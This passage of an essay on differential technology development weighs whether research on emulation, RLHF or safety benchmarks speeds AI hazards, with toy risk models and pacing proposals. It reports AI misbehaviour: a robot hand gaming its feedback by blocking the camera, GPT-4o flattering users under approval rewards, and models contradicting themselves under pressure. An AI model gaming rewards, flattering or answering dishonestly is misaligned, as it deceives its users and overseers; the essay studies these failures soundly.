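Whether a push for emulation helps depends on how likely each outcome is. As an invented example, suppose the chance that things go well is 60 percent if emulation comes first, 40 percent if synthetic AI does and 20 percent if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose also that a large research programme makes synthetic AI 10 percentage points less likely to come first, and that those points go to the other two.

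1. If 7 points go to emulation and 3 to neuromorphic AI, the chance of a good outcome changes by 7 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.2, a gain of 0.8 percentage points.
2. If 3 points go to emulation and 7 to neuromorphic AI, it falls by 0.8 points.
3. If they split evenly, nothing changes.

More generally, let E, S and N be the chances of a good outcome when emulation, synthetic AI or neuromorphic AI comes first. The programme helps only if the share of the shifted probability that reaches emulation is greater than

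(S − N) / (E − N).

With E at 60 percent and N at 20 percent, the answer depends heavily on how safe synthetic AI would be.

| Chance of a good outcome if synthetic AI comes first | Share that must go to emulation |
|---|---|
| 25% | More than 12.5% |
| 40% | More than 50% |
| 50% | More than 75% |
| 60% | No share is enough |

People who expect synthetic AI to go badly can support emulation research even if it mostly leads to neuromorphic AI. Someone who thinks synthetic AI has an even chance of going well should want strong evidence that the research will produce emulations.

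The 60 percent for emulation also depends on a second transition going well. Bostrom points out that synthetic AI would eventually be more powerful than emulations, so a world that got emulations first would still have to go through the arrival of AI. If the first transition has an 80 percent chance of going well, and the second then has a 75 percent chance, the chance that both go well is 60 percent. If the second chance is only 50 percent, the total drops to 40 percent, the same as for synthetic AI alone, and even a programme certain to produce emulation would gain nothing.

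The second transition may be easier if emulations already exist. If the leading project is six months ahead and runs its emulations at 100,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 50,000 subjective years to work on making AI safe. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that the people chosen for copying would probably be unusually capable and ethical, and that psychologists could screen the copies. But he also considers a world where firms copy whichever workers are most profitable. Competition in that world could be fierce, and firms might neglect safety.

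Timing can reverse the answer again. Suppose the programme in the first case also brings machine intelligence forward by a year, and each lost year of preparation lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, whichever kind arrives first. The gain of 0.8 points then becomes a loss of about 0.2 points.

A technology can be a safer route to advanced AI without being worth speeding up. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route. Another workshop, in 2011, put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 percent if AI designed from scratch came first, according to comments on the forum post *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. Yet its best guess was that people should not speed up emulation research, mainly because that would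 bring machine intelligence sooner.

### Whether the coupling is real

One commenter on the forum post doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first, arguing that an engineer who can simulate a neuron is about as far from building an intelligent machine as one who can make a transistor. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that some parts of the brain are simpler than the whole and so easier to simulate first.

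The second commenter has some historical support. Bostrom lists artificial neural networks and reinforcement learning among the AI techniques that drew on the study of brains and behaviour. But this history also blurs his distinction between synthetic and neuromorphic AI. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, but nobody assembled them from a detailed map of a brain. People could reasonably disagree about which category they belong to, and therefore about how much harm the coupling can still do.

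The coupling also varies by problem. Eth argues that neuromorphic AI mainly requires understanding the principles by which brains work, whereas emulation requires more detail about what each part does. He therefore proposes supporting *nanoscale neural probes*, tiny devices that could record activity inside living cells, because he thinks emulation is unlikely without them.

If the probes raised the chance of emulation by 10 points and lowered the chance of synthetic AI by the same amount, the invented figures above would give a gain of 2 points. The weakness of the proposal is that Eth also expects probes to reveal how the brain's circuits are arranged and what they do, which would be useful to designers of neuromorphic AI. His case depends on the probes helping emulation more than neuromorphic AI, and he has not measured either effect.

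The idea still has supporters. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) presented faster work on emulation and brain-computer interfaces as a possible case of differential technology development. The announcement for Foresight's *Neurotechnology Workshop* lists insight into building more human-like AI among the possible benefits of such work, although Bostrom warned about this coupling.

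Emulation also has to be close enough for promoting it to make a difference. Bostrom thought promoting emulation would appeal most to people who expect it and AI to arrive at about the same time by default. If emulation is decades behind AI, even a large programme may raise the chance that it arrives first by only a fraction of a percentage point.

### When a shared problem helps the hazard more

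Another example from the same forum discussion concerns decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. One participant had mostly stopped working on it because it seemed to help people build unsafe AI as much as safe AI. Even with a complete solution, researchers would have many other problems to solve before they could build a safe system, while someone who didn't care about safety would have fewer. Work that helps two technologies equally can therefore bring the less demanding one much closer to completion.

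Others objected that decision theory was inseparable from work on safe AI, and that a few people leaving the field would hardly slow anyone else. The first participant answered that the people in the discussion were a large share of those studying decision theory for AI, so their choices could matter more than it seemed.

They also considered doing the work in secret. Secrecy would weaken the coupling, but it would also prevent other safety researchers from using the results, and the participant who had stopped thought secrets were very hard to keep.

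### Learning from human feedback

The best-known dispute about coupling in AI concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Normally an engineer writes the reward as a formula, and if the formula is slightly wrong, the system can learn the wrong behaviour. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the formula with people's judgements:

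1. The system attempts a task, and a person watches two short clips of its behaviour.
2. The person chooses the better clip.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give scores that predict these choices. If it gives the clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Scores of 3 and 2 give 73 percent.
4. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model, while people compare more clips.

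A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula, from about 900 such comparisons that took less than an hour to make. The researchers presented the method as a step towards safe AI because it let people teach a goal they couldn't write down. But they also found that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping.

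Five years later the method proved commercially valuable. Language models learn to continue text, so an early model might answer a question with more questions. In "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on example answers and then on people's rankings of the models' own answers. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the feedback stage took less than 2 percent of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

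Christiano defended the work in "Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research" (2023). He argued that it was the simplest realistic way to train AI on goals that nobody can specify, and that researchers had to get it working before they could study harder cases, such as tasks that people can't evaluate without help. He also thought its effect on the pace of AI was small, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He saw a downside to delaying useful assistants, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress might have been more abrupt once they noticed. He didn't claim that all work on RLHF is good for safety.

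Critics answer that ChatGPT persuaded investors and rival companies to put far more money into AI, and that RLHF helped make it usable by the public. On this view, the relevant comparison is with a world where a clumsier product appeared later and attracted less attention. A small technical improvement can have a large effect if it makes a product good enough that ordinary people will use it.

Both sides agree on most of the technical facts but disagree about what would have happened without the research. Several kinds of evidence could help settle that disagreement.

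| Evidence | Would support Christiano | Would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Users try the same model trained by imitation alone | They use it almost as much | Many give up on it |
| Other groups' unpublished work from 2017 to 2022 | Several were close to the same method | None was |
| Companies' plans from before ChatGPT | Large investments already agreed | Plans changed after its release |
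| Later safety research | Much of it needed RLHF to work first | Most could have gone ahead without it |

There is partial evidence on the first two. In the 2022 study, raters preferred models trained on example answers over plain GPT-3, and preferred feedback-trained models over both. Imitation therefore provided some of the benefit, though paid raters may not behave like customers. Training from human feedback also predates the 2017 paper. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained simple agents from people's ratings by 2009, so somebody would probably have applied the idea to language models eventually, though people disagree about whether that would have taken one year or five.

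In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek complicated the argument by reporting that reinforcement learning had greatly improved its R1 model's mathematics and programming, mainly through rewards for answers that software could check. Critics can say that RLHF had already taught companies how to apply reinforcement learning to large language models, while defenders can reply that the most valuable use of reinforcement learning didn't depend on human preferences.

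The weakness seen in the robot hand also reappeared in an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 and said that one cause was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. RLHF trains systems to get approval, so its safety benefit is smaller than it looks if people can't tell good answers from pleasing ones. This strengthens the critics' case, although Christiano had always treated the method as a first step.

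### Questions for research proposals

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika tried to make researchers consider such side effects before starting work. Their "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" (2022) includes a sheet of questions to answer about a proposed project. Some ask how the work would make advanced AI safer. Others concern its balance between safety and *general capabilities*, the skills that make a system better at nearly everything:

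- Does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- Does it make progress on tasks that ordinary AI research already pursues?
- Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following instructions?
- Does the skill in question tend to go with general ability in people?
- Does the safety benefit arrive only as a consequence of greater capability?

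RLHF for language models would have done badly on the third question, because it improved instruction-following more than anything else. The 2017 experiments with simulated robots might have passed, because the application to chat assistants was still years away. The questions are easier to answer close to deployment, but there is less time then to act on the answers. They also rely on researchers to assess their own projects, and researchers who want funding have a reason to rate those projects favorably.

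### Measuring coupling with benchmarks

"Safetywashing" (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, replaced self-assessment with data. It asked whether scores on safety *benchmarks*, standard tests for AI models, rise simply because models become more capable. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the results of dozens of models on many tests of general ability, such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
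2. Combine them into one capability score for each model. The researchers used the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures as much as possible of the variation between models.
3. Calculate how closely the ranking of models by capability matches their ranking on each safety benchmark.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability. If they rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark, the correlation is 0.9, and most of the apparent progress in safety could be ordinary progress in AI. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.3, so the benchmark mostly measures something other than capability.

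Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability, including widely used tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without having done any work on safety, which the paper's title calls "safetywashing". For some hazards, more capable models scored worse on safety because they contained more knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The paper recommends that safety researchers concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

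A later study supported part of this. *TruthfulQA*, a popular test, consists of questions that many people get wrong, so a model can do well by knowing more. "The MASK Benchmark" (2025), by Ren and other researchers, separated knowledge from honesty. It recorded a model's answers under neutral conditions, then pressured the model to say something else and checked whether it contradicted itself. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. This supports the claim that the older tests were measuring the wrong thing, although the two studies share several authors and are not independent.

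However, a correlation between benchmarks describes how existing models differ. It doesn't measure coupling in the sense used here, which is the effect of doing a particular piece of research. Researchers might improve a score that normally rises with capability without making models any more capable. They might also find a method that improves a score uncorrelated with capability, which companies then use to build much stronger systems.

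A more direct test is to measure a model's general ability before and after applying a safety method. RLHF shows that this test could also mislead. In the 2022 study, feedback training at first made the models slightly worse on several standard language benchmarks, and the researchers had to change the training to reduce the decline. Months before ChatGPT's release, the test would have suggested that RLHF was safely uncoupled from general ability. If the critics are right, RLHF advanced capabilities by attracting customers and investors, an effect that no benchmark of the model's abilities would have detected.

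### What to ask about a single problem

The following questions bring in those less direct effects. Somebody outside the project should answer them too, without seeing the researchers' answers first.

1. Who would use the solution, and does it lower the risk directly or only if other people respond well?
2. What would somebody building the hazardous technology still lack after reading the result?
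3. By how many years would it bring forward the protective technology, and by how many the hazardous one?
4. Would the solution make something that people want to buy, and who would invest because of it?
5. How soon would another group solve the problem anyway?
6. What finding would change these answers, and when will somebody check for it?

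## Choosing which problem to speed up or slow down

By this point a funder has a list of problems, a rough date for each, and some idea of what else each solution would bring closer. To choose among them, the funder must decide what to minimise. The two obvious candidates are the chance that the hazardous technology arrives first and the expected length of the exposure period. The best project is often the same for both, but not always.

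### Order or exposure

The simplest model gives each technology a constant rate of arrival, so that the chance of getting it next year is the same however long people have worked on it. Let *h* be the rate for the hazardous technology and *p* the rate for the protective one. A rate of 0.1 a year means an average wait of 10 years. If the two arrivals are independent, protection comes first with probability

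p / (p + h).

If the hazard comes first, people wait another 1/p years on average for protection. The expected exposure period is therefore

(1/p) × h / (p + h).

If the hazard takes an average of 10 years to arrive and protection takes 15, protection comes first 40 percent of the time, and the expected exposure is 0.6 × 15 = 9 years. Doubling *p* and halving *h* both raise the chance of the right order to 57 percent. But doubling *p* reduces expected exposure to 3.2 years, while halving *h* reduces it only to 6.4, because halving *h* does not shorten the 15-year wait for protection when the hazard comes first.

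Which measure to use depends on how quickly the hazard does harm. Let *c* be the rate of catastrophe while the hazard exists without protection. The chance of a catastrophe before protection arrives is

h / (p + h) × c / (p + c).

| What changes | Protection first | Expected exposure | Catastrophe, if c is 0.01 a year | Catastrophe, if c is 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 9 years | 7.8% | 56% |
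| Protection arrives at twice the rate | 57% | 3.2 years | 3.0% | 38% |
| Hazard arrives at half the rate | 57% | 6.4 years | 5.6% | 40% |
| Both arrive at twice the rate | 40% | 4.5 years | 4.2% | 53% |

When catastrophe usually takes a long time to occur, its probability roughly follows expected exposure, and speeding up protection is much better than slowing the hazard. When it usually occurs within about a year, the outcome depends almost entirely on which technology arrives first, and the two options are almost equally good.

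Neither measure counts the time before the hazard arrives. The forum post *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* treats a later arrival as a separate benefit, because people are already working to reduce the risk and would have longer to do it. In the last row of the table, the hazard arrives after 5 years on average instead of 10, so any treaty or training programme that isn't on the dependency graph has half as long to take effect.

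### When work on protection also helps the hazard

Coupling changes the calculation because work on protection may also bring the hazard forward. Suppose the hazard is known to be due in year 12 and protection in year 15. A funder can bring protection forward by four years, to year 11.

| Hazard comes forward by | Coupling | Hazard arrives | Exposure period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.25 | Year 11 | None |
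| 2 years | 0.5 | Year 10 | 1 year |
| 4 years | 1 | Year 8 | 3 years |

If the work saves *s* years on protection and has coupling *k*, it shortens the exposure period by s(1 − k) years, until the period reaches zero. To eliminate a three-year exposure period, the work must save 4 years when *k* is 0.25, 6 years when it is 0.5 and 12 years when it is 0.75. When *k* is 0.9, it would have to save 30 years, which is impossible because protection is only 15 years away.

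An uncoupled problem that saves only two years also leaves an exposure period of one year, the same as the four-year saving with a coupling of 0.5. But the hazard still arrives in year 12 instead of year 10, so the uncoupled problem is the better choice at equal cost.

The same arithmetic applies to delay. If slowing work on a shared problem delays the hazard by four years and protection by two, the exposure period again falls to one year, and everyone has until year 16 to prepare. However, it is difficult to get enough groups to stop working on the problem. As in the example with three problems, these calculations hold only while the same chain of problems remains the longest.

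### Serial time

Some researchers defend work that makes AI more capable by saying that it contributes even more to *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Soares (2022) argues in *A note about differential technological development* that most such work does more harm than good.

In his toy model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are in five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are in four pieces that can also run in parallel, but each takes one person 25 years because its steps must be done in order. If AGI is 26 years away, all the research can be ready with a year to spare. If somebody completes the 900 person-years immediately but brings AGI forward by two years in doing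 so, AGI arrives in year 24, a year before the slow pieces are finished.

That trade brings the hazard two years closer. It doesn't bring alignment forward, because the 900 person-years of work it completes early had 21 years of slack. The trade looks excellent only when measured by the amount of research done, as 90 percent of the work in return for 8 percent of the time. Soares's objection is therefore a reason to measure coupling by arrival dates, as above, and to distrust any argument that compares amounts of progress.

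It is harder to say whether real alignment research looks like this. Soares thinks that theoretical understanding takes the most serial time, because fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts that last until a new generation replaces them. Observing how existing systems behave is easier to divide among many researchers. One commenter under Soares's post pointed out that his examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering often speeds up when many people join in, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody had worked out how to do it.

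One commenter also asked whether AGI has a serial core of its own. If its arrival depends on a few slow steps, researchers who speed up only the parallel parts of both fields don't bring AGI much closer, and the toy model's two-year loss disappears. The commenter guessed that Soares expects AGI to need few new insights, in which case almost any useful capabilities work would make it arrive sooner.

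Another reply was that nobody needs a complete theory before the first AGI. Researchers might develop methods that work well enough for current systems, then use those systems to work out how to align the next ones. This requires alignment methods to stay ahead of capabilities at every stage, and it works better if progress is gradual. It would also make delay less useful, because some research can't start until more capable systems exist. One commenter noted that people can mostly interpret what large image-recognition networks have learned, but not what small ones have.

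For example, suppose AGI arrives in year 26, and the decisive alignment work takes eight years but requires a kind of system that first appears in year 20. The work is finished in year 28, two years late. Delaying the whole field by five years moves all three dates by five years, so the work is still two years late. A longer interval between that system and AGI would help. One of Soares's critics similarly said that the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence matters most.

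Better tools can also reduce how much of the work is serial. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that research is limited either by labour and equipment or by the means of dividing, coordinating and combining the work, whichever is scarcer. Under this view, a funder facing a serial bottleneck should consider paying for those means, because more researchers would add little.

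### Risks that grow while people wait

Delaying a technology adds risk if the world is dangerous in the meantime. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished between *state risk*, which builds up the longer people remain in a vulnerable situation, and *step risk*, which comes with a particular transition. The danger of an asteroid strike is a state risk, since two centuries without a defence carry about twice the risk of one century. The danger that the first superintelligence escapes control is mainly a step risk.

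McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, used the distinction to ask whether superintelligence should come sooner or later. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a similarly permanent loss, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. He weighed this against the other risks that an aligned superintelligence could remove. The philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year. On these numbers, delay is worthwhile because a year of alignment research removes far more risk than a year of exposure to natural risks adds.

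Human-made risks are much larger, but not large enough to reverse the result. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimates a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century, or about 0.03 percent a year. A year's delay would still remove about thirty times as much risk as it added. This assumes that each year of delay removes one percentage point of risk, a guess McAleese describes as very uncertain. He also notes that delay could mean facing other dangerous transitions, such as advanced synthetic biology, without a superintelligence to help.

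If each year of preparation achieves less than the one before, there is a best time to stop waiting. Suppose the step risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by a twentieth of its current value, while other dangers bring a 0.5 percent risk each year. Waiting is clearly worthwhile in the first year, when it removes 2.5 points of step risk. After about 33 years, when the step risk is down to roughly 9 percent, another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes.

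*Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, reports that by 2014 he considered the state risks of the world before advanced AI low compared with the step risk from AI. It also includes a dissenting argument based on the *Great Filter*, the idea that some obstacle prevents nearly all life from spreading visibly across space. If that obstacle lies in humanity's future, existing dangers may be worse than they look. But it could equally lie in the past, at the origin of life for example, so the argument only weakly supports hurrying.

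### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom gave several reasons in 2002 for wanting superintelligence before nanotechnology. People would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence anyway, and a superintelligence could then advise on policy. It could also speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except by making it easier to emulate a human brain.

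If the transitions to nanotechnology and superintelligence are both unavoidable, each is a step risk, meaning a one-time risk from the transition itself. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe without help from the other technology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the risk from nanotechnology to 2 percent, the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78 percent.

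Putting superintelligence first may also mean building it with less preparation, which would raise its risk above 20 percent. In this example, that order is still better as long as the risk stays below about 35 percent. Bostrom's premise is that people must face the danger sometime, but how great the danger is may depend on when they face it.

Nielsen questions another step, commenting that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps offence more than defence. Suppose dangerous nanotechnology is ten years of work away and the defence against it is fourteen, so the exposure period is four years.

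- A superintelligence that makes all this work ten times faster brings the hazard in 1 year and the defence in 1.4 years, an exposure of about five months.
- If it speeds up the hazard tenfold but the defence only twofold, perhaps because defences need slow trials and installation, they arrive in years 1 and 7. The exposure period grows to six years.

Bostrom's case therefore holds only if superintelligence doesn't strongly favour the attacker and if its first users want it to work on defence. Nielsen points out that making one AI system respect human values doesn't make an enemy's system do so. Yet he is coming to think it at least plausible that we will need to use superintelligence to develop protective technology, which he finds unsettling.

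### Hastening a hazard so that people prepare

A different argument for speeding up a hazard concerns how society reacts. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, discusses a version that Bostrom took from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. For some dangerous technology X, it goes as follows:

1. The risks of X are great, and reducing them will take a long period of serious preparation.
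2. Preparation will begin only when broad parts of society take X seriously.
3. They will do that only when a large effort to develop X is under way.
4. An effort that starts earlier takes longer to succeed, because the technologies it needs are less advanced.
5. An early start therefore leaves more time to prepare, so the effort should begin at once.

Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning *second-guessing* because it involves predicting how others will respond to a message or action and choosing the one that will produce the desired response. It works when the numbers are favourable. Suppose developing X would take 25 years if the effort began today, but 10 years if it began in year 20. Starting today would bring X in year 25 instead of year 30, but would give society 25 years of serious preparation instead of 10.

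The advantage disappears if the public ignores the effort until impressive results appear five years before X arrives. The public then has five years to prepare with or without the early start. Starting early only brings the hazard forward by five years, and the few people already preparing lose time they would have used.

Preparation doesn't always need broad public concern. For example, Shor's description of a quantum attack was enough to get cryptographers working on a defence. A published demonstration or a precise forecast may therefore prompt enough specialists to start preparing, even without a large programme to build X.

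Häggström objects to second-guessing mainly because it harms public debate. If people say whatever they think will have the best effect, nobody can tell what anyone believes. Bostrom shared this worry and thought there might be a moral case for avoiding second-guessing. He also warned that others can ignore, misunderstand or distort a message once it enters politics, so its effect may have little to do with what the sender wanted.

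Häggström had a personal reason to consider Drexler's argument, since he had worked on projects that ultimately aimed at AGI. He defended that work on different grounds, saying that by taking part he could increase the share of AI researchers who care about controlling it. He admitted that he might be deluding himself. His defence is easier to test than Drexler's argument, because one can check whether his colleagues changed what they worked on.

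### How ordinary projects are ordered

Managers' reasons for doing one project before another can conflict with reducing exposure. A common rule is to do the hardest part first. Suppose a product needs two parts that cost $4 million each, one with a 90 percent chance of success and the other with a 30 percent chance. Starting with the easy part costs 4 + 0.9 × 4 = $7.6 million on average, because the firm usually goes on to pay for both. Starting with the hard part costs 4 + 0.3 × 4 = $5.2 million on average. The chance of finishing the product is 27 percent either way, but the firm learns about a likely failure sooner if it starts with the hard part.

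A firm may also order its projects by what it would learn if each succeeded. *Technology Trajectories and the Selection of Optimal R&D Project Sequences* treats each project as an option, which the firm can drop if early results are bad. In its analysis, the value of the best sequence is especially sensitive to the choice of the first project. A good first project for a firm is one that teaches widely useful skills, but for somebody worried about a hazard, those skills are a likely source of coupling.

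The DNA-screening example shows how the rules can conflict. Predicting a gene's function is the hardest problem, so a cautious manager would wait until prediction works before paying for any work on testing. Suppose that preparing the tests in advance costs $10 million and that prediction has a 30 percent chance of never working. Waiting saves an expected $3 million. But if prediction does work, the harmful design software arrives with it, and screening arrives six months later than it would have if the tests had been ready.

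Doing the hard part first still makes sense when it could show that a planned defence is impossible, because people then have more time to develop another one.

### A speed limit while people learn

Two economic models from 2026 address how a regulator who doesn't know some crucial fact should pace a dangerous technology. In the first, from Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the regulator doesn't know whether the technology is harmful. The paper distinguishes *learning by doing*, in which scaling up a technology reveals its effects, from *learning by waiting*, in which information arrives with time. Scaling up is irreversible in the model, so learning by doing can leave people stuck with a harmful technology, while waiting delays any benefits.

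A two-year example shows why a firm and society may disagree. A technology has a 70 percent chance of benefiting society by 10 units a year and a 30 percent chance of harming it by 20 units a year. People will learn whether it is good or bad after one year.

1. If the firm scales up at once, society expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 a year, or 2 in total.
2. If it waits a year and scales up only after good news, society expects 0.7 × 10 = 7.
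3. A firm that gets all the gains but pays only a quarter of the harm expects 5.5 a year from scaling up at once, or 11 in total. It expects 7 from waiting, so it scales up at once.

A regulator could fix this by forbidding the technology in the first year and lifting the ban after good news. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the general form of this rule an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows, and sets that level as the firm's maximum.

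They prove that, within the model, no other rule guarantees society a better result across all the information the firm might have and all the ways its interests might differ from society's. This is partly because the firm is more eager than society to scale up, so if it stops below the limit, it probably has private information that makes waiting worthwhile, and society benefits from waiting too. Their second theorem shows that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, this is the only such rule that a regulator would never want to replace later with a better one.

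The main model is about learning, but Koh and Sanguanmoo say it can also include protective work. In that version, a harmful technology has some chance of becoming safe in each period, and this chance is the same or lower when the technology is already widespread. Waiting therefore gives people time both to learn and to develop protection, and the optimal speed limit reflects both.

This supports using pacing alongside choosing problems, because a limit that gives defenders time is more useful if somebody is funding the defence. But the model assumes one firm, no foreign rival and perfect enforcement. It also assumes that the regulator can identify the best path given what it knows, which is the hardest part in practice.

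### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a different unknown, how much protection safety research provides. He models a leading AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and doing safety research. A regulator wants to promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below some ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. The second promise matters because a rival might catch up.

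The model includes both kinds of risk. State risk grows with the time that the company operates a system, and step risk comes with each advance to a stronger one. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state risk per month + step risk per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

If researchers learn nothing from a slowdown, it leaves the total step risk the same and adds months of state risk. A permanent cut in the share of computing power used for capability research then makes catastrophe more likely, by 5.4 percentage points in one of Gan's examples.

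For his numbers Gan relies mostly on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. It supposes that development from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan then asks whether the regulator can keep both promises:

1. Without protection, the final system's state risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
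2. At the productivity that fits the group's judgements, one halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Eighteen months of development plus a year of allowed delay gives 30 months, which seems enough.
4. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

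To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Gan proposes that the company spend a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so the delayed path takes 12.5 percent of the company's computing power instead of 50, and the rest goes to safety research. The company can keep both promises this way as long as research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Gan doesn't know whether any policy works between 57 and 69 percent.

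The main cost falls on customers, who would get no service for the first 30 months in the strictest version. Gan compares several policies:

| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Catastrophe at assumed productivity | Loss of five-year service value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then usual safety research | 108% | 9% | 4.7% |
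| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40% of computing power to safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 2% | 13% |

The last policy still leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed.

Gan also works out when a month's pause reduces risk. Let *m* be the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* the total hazard still ahead and *w* the monthly hazard of standing still. A short pause helps if

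m × A > w.

Early in his scenario, *m* is about 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a pause has a large benefit. By about month 16, the current system is already dangerous and less hazard lies ahead, so a pause at the usual level of safety research does harm. As in the earlier example of waiting 33 years, delay eventually does more harm than good.

But this result depends on early safety research continuing to protect later systems. If safety research triples in productivity by the end, and half of all knowledge becomes obsolete along the way, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately. No start date for this pause keeps the danger below the ceiling.

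These figures follow from assumed inputs and aren't estimates of the real danger. Some forecasters and surveys put the chance of AI catastrophe far below 75 percent. Gan finds that a lower chance doesn't change the productivity limits if the ceiling falls in proportion, but a funder would still need to know whether the reduction in risk is worth the cost. The model also assumes that a regulator can measure danger month by month and tell safety research from capability research, though Gan acknowledges that telling them apart is hard.

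Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, meaning how much a month of it reduces the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who knows only that productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level has to impose the policy that costs customers 13 percent, while one who knows it is at least 100 percent can use the policy that costs them 4.1 percent. Research on measuring productivity can therefore be worth funding even if it doesn't directly make any AI system safer.

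## Ways of moving a problem forward or back, and their record

A funder can speed up work on a problem by paying scientists to work on it or promising to buy the solution. It can slow the work by withholding money, and a government can also order secrecy or impose a ban. Economists have measured the effects of several such policies by comparing the scientists or firms affected with similar ones that were not. They usually counted papers, patents or new drugs, so a funder still has to work out how much sooner or later a policy would lead to a solution.

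### Paying scientists to change topic

Many scientists who apply to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) propose their own topics. The agency also holds competitions on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each. Myers (2019), in *Scientist-led or mission-oriented*, compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the competition's subject. Both effects faded after four to five years.

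Myers also used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much funding it takes to make them change direction. Scientists whose earlier work is further from a competition's subject have to give up more to compete for the same money. He found that it takes about $4 million in expected funding to make a scientist take on a project 30 percent different from their earlier work, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. However, Myers (2020) adds in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted grants may be worth the extra cost, because more productive scientists apply for them.

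These results favour problems that scientists can finish within one grant. In the DNA-screening example, testing takes a year, but the prediction problem takes six, which is longer than the effect of a single award would last. Recruiting people who already work on something similar is also cheaper. Myers knows of no grant that pays a laboratory simply to change its focus, so nobody knows whether such a grant would be a better way to recruit people whose current work is less similar.

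### Promising a market

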